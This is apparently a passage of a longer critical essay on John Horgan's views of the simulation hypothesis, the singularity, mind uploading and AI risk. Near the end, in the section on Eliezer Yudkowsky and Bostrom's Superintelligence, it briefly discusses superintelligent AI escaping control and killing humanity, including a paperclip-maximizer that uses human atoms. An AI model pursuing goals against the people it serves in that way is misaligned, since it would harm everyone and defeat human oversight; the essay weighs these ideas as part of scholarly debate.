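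Virk (2025), in *The simulation hypothesis as a new technoscientific religious narrative*, accepts that the hypothesis resembles religion and treats this as a merit. He argues that mystics have always described ultimate reality with the technology of their day, such as wheels, scrolls and books, and that the video game is the latest metaphor. In a Hindu story he retells, the ascetic Narada asks the god Vishnu to explain *maya*, the illusion that makes up the world. Vishnu tells him to plunge into a pond, and Narada becomes a princess, who grows up, marries, loses her family in a war and throws herself on the funeral pyre. The pyre turns back into the pond, and Vishnu asks Narada which son he is mourning.

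The story of Narada fits only one of the two kinds of simulation that Virk distinguishes. In that kind, as in *The Matrix*, we are players whose real bodies are somewhere else, which is close to the idea of a soul that enters a body. In the other kind, we are characters made entirely of code, with no player outside. Bostrom's ancestor simulations are of this second kind, so no one in them could return to a life outside, as Narada does when he climbs out of the pond. Chalmers also discusses Narada in his book *Reality+* (2022), and Virk notes that Chalmers gives at least one chapter to whether God is a programmer. But the book's central thesis is that virtual reality is genuine reality, so Chalmers would not call a simulated world an illusion.

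Virk says that scientists who call the hypothesis a religion are doing "boundary work", the sociologist Thomas Gieryn's term for rhetoric that denies a pursuit the standing of science. The term fits Horgan's phrase quite well, although Horgan is a journalist. But some people have used the simulation hypothesis to repackage religion. Virk mentions a recent organization dedicated to "simulation creationism", which looks for parallels with Christianity, and a group of Mormon transhumanists whose argument for God refers to the hypothesis.

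None of this makes the hypothesis false. A likeness to religion counts against an idea only if the two share a fault. Contradicting the fossil record would be such a fault, but Bostrom's hypothesis doesn't do that. Another is explaining things too easily, and some of his followers do this. Hossenfelder says that "the programmer did it" takes us back to the age of mythology, and even Beane and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the energy of empty space might be a rounding error in the program, though they add that nobody can test this at present. The complaint mostly doesn't apply to Bostrom, because he does not offer the simulators as an explanation of anything in physics.

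Horgan's suspicion may be about motives. In a column, Horgan (2014) called multiverses "not only unscientific but also immoral" and said that, like religious visions of paradise, they were an escapist distraction from the world's problems. Two years later he made almost the same complaint about simulations. If people believe in simulators because they long for a creator, we have a reason to look harder at their arguments, but we can't tell from the motive whether the arguments are good.

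### Whether it puts humans at the centre

Horgan's charge of neo-geocentrism is partly a charge of vanity. In the passage that SocraticGadfly quotes, he blames "innate narcissism" for both the old Earth-centered astronomy and the new theories. Ancestor simulations are easy to criticize this way because they would be organized around the Earth. Their subject is human history, and the program uses its computing power on whatever people can see.

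If someone is simulating the world we see, that world would be only a tiny part of what exists and, as Bostrom says, would not be at the fundamental level of reality. The simulation hypothesis would therefore make our place even less central than Copernicus did when he moved us from the centre of the cosmos, because the whole visible cosmos would be running on someone's computer. The simulators would be interested in us the way a historian is interested in medieval peasants.

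Bostrom's reasoning also assumes that we are not special, because the indifference principle treats each of us as an ordinary member of the population. When the physicist Sean Carroll interviewed him in *Nick Bostrom on Anthropic Selection and Living in a Simulation*, Bostrom argued that cosmologists need a similar assumption. They measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a big enough universe, chance fluctuations would lead a few observers to measure 2.7 even if the true average were 3.1, so our measurement is compatible with both values. It favours 2.7 only if we assume that we are probably typical observers. Carroll answered that most physicists would talk about a typical *place* instead. Bostrom thought the difference could matter, because observers may be crowded into small regions.

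Horgan could press that point, since a method that counts observers does give minds a special role. But counting minds doesn't imply that the universe exists for them. It is vainer to assume that posthumans would want to simulate us at all, though Bostrom needs only a few of them to want to, and he allows that practically none may.

### The danger of running simulations

The most interesting objection to giving the hypothesis a high probability challenges this assumption, and it does not depend on the hypothesis being religious or unfalsifiable. In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, published in *Analysis*, Harris grants that simulated people can be conscious and that posthuman civilizations could simulate vast numbers of them, but argues that these civilizations would be afraid to do so.

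If the unsimulated world is level 0, the simulations its people run are level 1, the simulations inside those are level 2, and so on. If the people at level 0 run many simulations, there is no obvious reason why those at level 1 would be less keen to do so, and the number of simulations grows with each level. So if we are simulated, we have no reason to think we are near level 0. But the computers at level 0 ultimately run every simulation, and their power is finite, so eventually someone will start a simulation that they can't support. That could end the world for everyone inside, though the people at level 0 might lose little more than a program.

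A civilization may be able to run an ancestor simulation without knowing which level it is on. Its simulation might be the one that overloads the system. Even if it isn't, the people it creates may run their own simulations, and one of those might. Or the simulators below, seeing the danger to themselves, might shut the civilization down as soon as it tries. Every posthuman civilization is in this position, including the one at level 0, which cannot be sure that it is there. Self-preservation gives them all a reason not to run simulations, so Bostrom's second proposition is probably true. Harris notes the irony that our inability to rule out the hypothesis becomes a reason to give it less credence.

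He anticipates the reply that civilizations take foolish risks, as ours does with nuclear weapons and the climate. In those cases, he says, a country that holds back alone may lose out to others that don't, but a civilization that declines to run simulations protects itself whatever the others do. More efficient computing wouldn't remove the fear either, because anything a civilization learned about computers would be true of its own level and might not hold for any computer simulating it.

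Bostrom says elsewhere that simulators could avoid an overload by stopping their simulated civilizations from using too much computing power, or by ending them soon after they start. This would limit the computing load at level 0, but it would give everyone else more reason to worry, since it is what Harris expects them to fear.

Harris builds on work by the philosopher Preston Greene, who noticed a more serious difficulty. If almost every civilization avoids running simulations, almost nobody is simulated, so a civilization that works this out has little to fear and might run them after all. If many did so, the danger would return. Fear of this kind could make simulations rarer, but it's hard to see how it could keep them extremely rare.

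The second proposition requires that posthuman civilizations running such simulations be extremely rare, as Bostrom points out in a short reply on his website. If even a tiny fraction of civilizations value simulations above their own safety, or a few of their members run them against everyone else's wishes, most people like us could still be simulated. With the invented figures used earlier, where one civilization in a hundred becomes posthuman and each interested one runs a million simulations, half of all people would be simulated if only one posthuman civilization in ten thousand were reckless enough to run them. Harris has therefore not established the second proposition, but unlike Horgan, he has given a reason to think it somewhat more likely and the simulation hypothesis somewhat less likely.

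## Horgan on the singularity, transhumanism and AI risk

Horgan criticized technological substitutes for God long before he mentioned Bostrom. *The End of Science* has a chapter on what he calls "scientific theology". In 2008 he turned to the singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and transforms or replaces humanity. Many who look forward to it are transhumanists, who think we should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. Horgan has written far more about these subjects than about simulations, and he gives reasons for his criticism.

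### Scientific theology

In *Freeman Dyson's Disturbing Scientific Theology*, Horgan (2024) describes an "odd little scientific field" that speculates about what intelligence will become once it no longer needs a body. He calls it theology because it addresses old religious questions, such as why we are here and whether we could attain eternal bliss. The column updates a profile from his 1996 book.

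In his obituary *Scientific Rebel Freeman Dyson Dies*, Horgan credits Dyson, a physicist who helped invent the quantum theory of electromagnetism, with envisioning the singularity decades before anyone called it that. In 1979 Dyson proposed that intelligence could survive forever in an expanding universe, perhaps as a cloud of charged particles, if it used energy sparingly. He later imagined the whole universe becoming one mind, and did not clearly distinguish such a mind from God.

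Horgan is most interested in Dyson's "principle of maximum diversity", the idea that the laws of nature make the universe as interesting as possible, so that life can exist but is never easy. Horgan reads this as an answer to the problem of evil, the question of why a loving God would create such a painful world. When Horgan brought it up in a 1993 interview, Dyson called it "a poetic fancy", but Horgan suspected that Dyson meant it more seriously. Horgan finds the answer chilling but says he hasn't found a better one, so he isn't always dismissing an idea when he calls it theology.

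Horgan was much harder on Frank Tipler's Omega Point theory, in which the godlike computer at the end of the universe also resurrects the dead. In *The End of Science* he called the theory untestable and "bunk". In 2024 he asked Tipler why that judgment was wrong, and Tipler answered with an outline of a proof.

Stephen Hawking showed that black holes slowly evaporate. Tipler argues that if a black hole evaporated completely, it would violate unitarity, the rule in quantum mechanics that information is never lost. He concludes that the universe must end before any black hole evaporates completely, and that it can only end by collapsing. If parts of the collapsing universe lost contact with each other, he argues, its entropy would have to fall towards zero, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. He therefore concludes that everything must end in a single point, and says he has shown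 that intelligent life has to be there to guide the collapse.

Many physicists would reject the first step, because a black hole could evaporate completely without breaking the rule if its radiation carried the information away. Tipler also says the theory passes a test. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, paid for an apparatus to look for an unusual field in the radiation left over from the big bang, and Tipler reports seeing the expected signal every time. But that signal would be evidence about the beginning of the universe, not about the resurrection, which is supposed to happen at the end. Horgan left readers to judge for themselves.

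### Uploading and the neural code

Horgan (2008) describes the usual forecast of the singularity in *The Consciousness Conundrum*, an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. In this forecast, brain chips will turn us into cyborgs, and later we will "upload" our minds to computers and live there forever. Its best-known proponent is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who says he follows an anti-ageing regimen so that he will still be alive when immortality becomes possible. Horgan, who was 54 and had a bad knee, wrote that he would love to believe the forecast.

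Horgan is skeptical of the singularity, mainly because nobody knows how a brain produces a mind. Believers in the singularity often treat the brain as a computer and estimate its speed. If it has a quadrillion synapses (connections between nerve cells), each handling about ten electrical pulses a second, it performs ten quadrillion operations a second. In a 2008 article, Horgan accepted that supercomputers would probably pass this figure within a decade. Some had done so by 2016, when he updated the article for Scientific American as *The Singularity and the Neural Code*.

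Speed is no help, he argues, without the "neural code", the rules by which the brain turns those pulses into perceptions, memories and intentions. Neuroscientists have proposed many such codes:

- In a rate code, only the number of pulses matters. Edgar Adrian found in the 1930s that a sensory neuron fires faster as the stimulus gets stronger.
- In a temporal code, the timing matters too. The sequences 010101 and 100011 have the same number of pulses, so a rate code treats them as identical, but a temporal code can give them different meanings.
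- In a population code, the message lies in the joint activity of many neurons. Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested in 1990 that neurons firing together 40 times a second play a key part in consciousness.

Koch later helped find single neurons that respond to pictures of a particular person, such as Bill Clinton, which suggests that small groups of cells may also carry meaningful messages. He told Horgan that there may be no universal code.

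Horgan's most ambitious argument comes from the neurobiologist Steven Rose. Rose says that a "cerebroscope" that recorded everything in his brain as he watched a red bus come down the street could not reveal what he felt. A bus nearly ran him over when he was a child, he explains, and his response depends on his whole history. Horgan concludes that each mind is "fundamentally irreducible" and certainly not simple enough to move to another medium.

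That conclusion goes too far. Rose may well be right that nobody could interpret the recording, but an upload doesn't require that. The copy only has to work as the original did. The near miss can affect Rose today only through traces it left in his brain and body, so a complete enough copy would include them. Making such a copy would be difficult in practice. Rose suspects that hormones and genes also process information in the brain, in which case the brain's computing power may be many orders of magnitude greater than an estimate based on pulses alone.

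Kurzweil argued that the brain is far simpler than it looks because its design is in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* (2010), Horgan answered that geneticists and neuroscientists kept discovering deeper levels of complexity, and that decoding the genome had so far done little for medicine. He could have replied more directly by citing his own 2008 article, in which the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman points out that every brain is unique and keeps changing with experience. Even if the genome specifies how to grow a brain, it doesn't contain what that brain later learns.

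The philosopher Susan Schneider told Horgan about another problem for people who want to live forever. In the 2020 interview *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, he asked how she could call herself a transhumanist and still doubt mind uploading. She replied that even if the technology worked, it would create a digital double while the original person died on the scanning table. She also thinks it is an open question whether microchips can support consciousness.

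Most of this criticism does not affect Bostrom's simulation argument, although both uploading and ancestor simulations depend on running minds on computers. Kurzweil expects success within decades, whereas Bostrom's argument does not depend on when posthumans succeed. They also do not need to extract anyone's memories or preserve anyone's identity, because the argument only requires simulated people to have experiences like ours. Even if simulating a brain took a million times more computation than Bostrom's highest estimate, his planet-sized computer could still simulate the mental history of humankind in about fifteen seconds. Schneider's doubt about microchips is the more serious objection, because Bostrom's argument requires simulated people to be conscious.

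### The wish for transcendence

Horgan's 2008 article ended by calling the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He borrowed the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod's joke, "the rapture for nerds", a reference to the belief that Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. In *The Singularity*, Sullivan quoted this passage on his blog as Horgan's "bottom line". Horgan repeated the joke in the 2016 update, some months before he called the simulation hypothesis creationism repackaged for nerds, so the later phrase may well echo MacLeod's.

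Horgan likens belief in the singularity to religious faith. Kurzweil told the New York Times that he intends to live for hundreds of years and bring back his dead father. Horgan, who debated him at the 2008 Singularity Summit, described the event as "a revival meeting for the faithful". When the Times listed the movement's rich and clever admirers, Horgan said he also knew smart Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith didn't make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible.

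Horgan (2009) used his harshest language in the Newsweek essay *Science Cult*. He called the singularity "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science", though he admitted that part of him found Kurzweil's prophecies highly entertaining. The science writer Carl Zimmer called the essay "devastating" in Scientific American, then went to a singularity meeting to judge for himself.

The website Singularity Hub replied to Horgan in 2010 that the subject needed better critics, and *Singularity Schtick* gives some grounds for that criticism. In it, Horgan wonders whether Kurzweil still believes his own predictions or only repeats them to sell books and health supplements, but we would learn nothing about brains or computers from the answer.

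Messerly (2016), in *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?*, makes the more careful reply that things we long for can turn out to be true. He also objects that Horgan treats technological and religious immortality as the same kind of belief. Messerly argues that the evidence is against religious immortality because the dead don't talk to us, whereas Horgan himself concedes that cracking the neural code might make uploading possible. Messerly is right that the comparison proves nothing by itself, and Horgan would presumably say the same of smart Catholics. But Horgan called Kurzweil's timetable absurd, and showing that uploading is possible in principle does little to support that timetable. The wish for transcendence may help explain why people accept such a timetable on thin evidence, but Horgan needs the neuroscience to show that the evidence is thin.

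### The complaint about distraction

Horgan also says that engineers and scientists should be helping to address terrorism, nuclear proliferation, poverty, climate change and epidemics instead of indulging in "escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies" like the singularity. He makes much the same moral complaint about multiverses and simulations.

Horgan doesn't estimate how many people or how much money the singularity takes away from these problems. Much of the research he discusses, such as implants for deaf, blind and paralysed people, would be worth doing even if nobody hoped to live forever. Messerly grants that bringing about the singularity may not be a top priority but adds that cracking the neural code might help solve most of our other problems, which is also speculative. Horgan's complaint also depends on his first argument, because preparing for the singularity is a poor use of talent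 if it is remote, but it's hard to think of a better use if machines are about to surpass us.

### Yudkowsky and the fear of AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pressed Horgan on this point in 2016. Horgan begins *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* by admitting that their first interview, in 2008, "didn't go well" because he had wrongly assumed that Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

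Yudkowsky agrees with Kurzweil that machines could become much smarter than people, but disagrees with him about almost everything else. He regards AI as a software problem, so he thinks graphs of computing power can't predict when it will arrive. He doesn't expect humans and machines to merge before then. He compares the idea to fitting a horse with a mechanical suit. Engineers could not attempt that until cars had existed for a hundred years, and the horse would still lose a race to a car. Above all, he thinks the outcome will be bad unless people do a lot of difficult work first. He stopped using the word "singularity" because it had too many incompatible meanings.

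A person can fear superintelligent AI without hoping for the singularity, and Horgan's religious diagnosis fits the hope much better than the fear. A wish for transcendence might explain why someone expects to live forever in cyberspace, but not why someone expects an AI to kill everybody. A critic could call the second expectation apocalyptic, though it includes no promise of heaven.

When Horgan asked Yudkowsky why he was wrong to call the singularity an escapist fantasy, Yudkowsky replied, "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people." The empirical question here is what happens when an AI becomes good enough to improve itself. Suppose each improvement lets it find another one *k* times as large. If *k* is 0.5, the improvements shrink and never add up to more than twice the first. If *k* is 1.5, they grow, and the eleventh is about 58 times as large as the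 first. Yudkowsky's point is that *k* depends on computer science, and that the existence of escapists doesn't tell us its value, since some people will be escapists whatever it is.

Yudkowsky offers some indirect evidence that human intelligence is nowhere near a limit. Chess programs kept improving after they passed the best human players. Humans evolved from the ancestors we share with chimpanzees without brains becoming exponentially larger. Nerve fibres carry signals at about a millionth of the speed of light, and he sees no reason to think that the brain's software is closer to perfect than its hardware. This evidence makes superhuman machines plausible, but it doesn't establish the value of *k*, and a machine could surpass us through many years of ordinary research rather than one rapid burst of self-improvement.

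Yudkowsky addresses the waste of talent by describing two possible worlds. In one, superintelligence never comes or is easy to control, and the money spent on his institute should have gone to mosquito nets. In the other, people buy the nets, and the children they save grow up but are then killed by an AI that nobody learned to control. Yudkowsky thinks the second world is the probable one, whereas Horgan's complaint depends on the first.

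Horgan said he liked to think that superintelligent beings would be nonviolent, because they would see that violence is stupid, and asked whether he was being naive. Yudkowsky thought he was, arguing that a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips isn't making a mistake when it uses our atoms for them, because its goal was never to do what we think it should.

Bostrom similarly argues in *Superintelligence* that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Horgan doesn't seem to have responded to the book, or to *Deep Utopia* (2024), in which Bostrom asks what people would live for if technology had solved all their problems. No column title in the index on Horgan's site mentions either book. In 2020, Schneider mentioned Bostrom to him as one of several people who warn that superintelligent systems would be hard to control. Horgan's next question in the published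 transcript is about extraterrestrials. His views on Kurzweil don't show what he thinks of Bostrom's books, since the warning in *Superintelligence* is much closer to Yudkowsky's.

Horgan has raised the danger of extinction at least once, when he asked Tipler whether AI might destroy us. Tipler wasn't worried. He said superhuman AIs would know they could resurrect us at the Omega Point, so killing us would amount to putting us "on ice".

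### Horgan's doubts and AI's progress

Horgan began as a believer in AI. Mind Matters' *Why Did a Prominent Science Writer Come To Doubt the AI Takeover?* quotes a December 2020 column in which he recalls that, early in his science journalism career, he edited an article predicting that AI would soon replace experts in law, medicine and finance. He assumed that researchers would eventually build an all-purpose machine like HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but then progress stalled and funding dried up.

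By 2020 he was "an AI doubter". One of his examples was a Google program said to beat professionals at diagnosing breast cancer, which other scientists criticized because Google had not released the details of its methods and code. He also endorsed Erik Larson's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), for exposing a "vast gap" between the science of AI and the claims people make for it. (Mind Matters belongs to the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, so Horgan might not enjoy its approval.)

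The gap has since narrowed a great deal. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. For the best public models, the estimate was about one hour in March 2025 and has since risen to many hours. These are largely software tasks with answers that can be checked, so they cover only part of what a lawyer or a doctor does. Still, today's models can do far more than the computers of 2009, when Horgan quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that machines couldn't tell a cat from a dog.

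None of this brings uploading much closer. Engineers built these models without deciphering the neural code, and a program that can do a person's work doesn't contain that person's memories. But Horgan had also asked Yudkowsky whether anyone could create a superintelligence without knowing how our brains work. Yudkowsky answered that you can build an aeroplane without knowing how a bird flies, and the evidence so far supports him. Our ignorance of the brain is still a good reason to doubt that Kurzweil will live forever in a computer, but it has turned out to be a poor reason to doubt that machines will become very capable.

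Horgan's more recent comments are mostly about how AI affects people now, including him. Mind Matters' *Once a Supporter, Science Writer Airs Doubts About Free Will* (2023) reports that ChatGPT made him wonder whether he was just "ChatGPT-Me". He published *Will AI Save Us From AI?* and *The Singularity Cult* in October 2025, and *I Hate AI!* in March 2026. *Seven Limits of Knowledge* (Horgan, 2026), published that September, links to *The Singularity Cult* and *I Hate AI!* and accuses tech moguls of selling devices that "addict, distract and depress us" while telling us it is for our own good. He now says the moguls "seem to believe their own bullshit", whereas in 2010 he wondered whether Kurzweil was only pretending to believe. Later that month, in *Ass-Kissing AI Agents Are Disrupting My Life*, Horgan (2026) wrote that AI "freaks me out" and described an email from an AI agent named Wren.

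He can still take superintelligence seriously as a thought experiment. Dyson and the physicist David Deutsch expect a cosmic intelligence to go on making discoveries forever. Horgan disagreed in the February 2026 column that recalls his 1981 trip, and predicted that no such mind could answer the question that drove him mad. The column is about the limits of knowledge, and he doesn't discuss whether a superintelligence would be dangerous to us.

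His religious reading of the singularity still holds despite the progress in AI, because people can have religious hopes for a technology that works. His complaint about distraction is harder to maintain in its old form. It may still apply to someone who spends a career on uploading, but Horgan now counts AI among the things hurting people, so by his own standard the engineers who try to make it less harmful are working on one of the world's problems.
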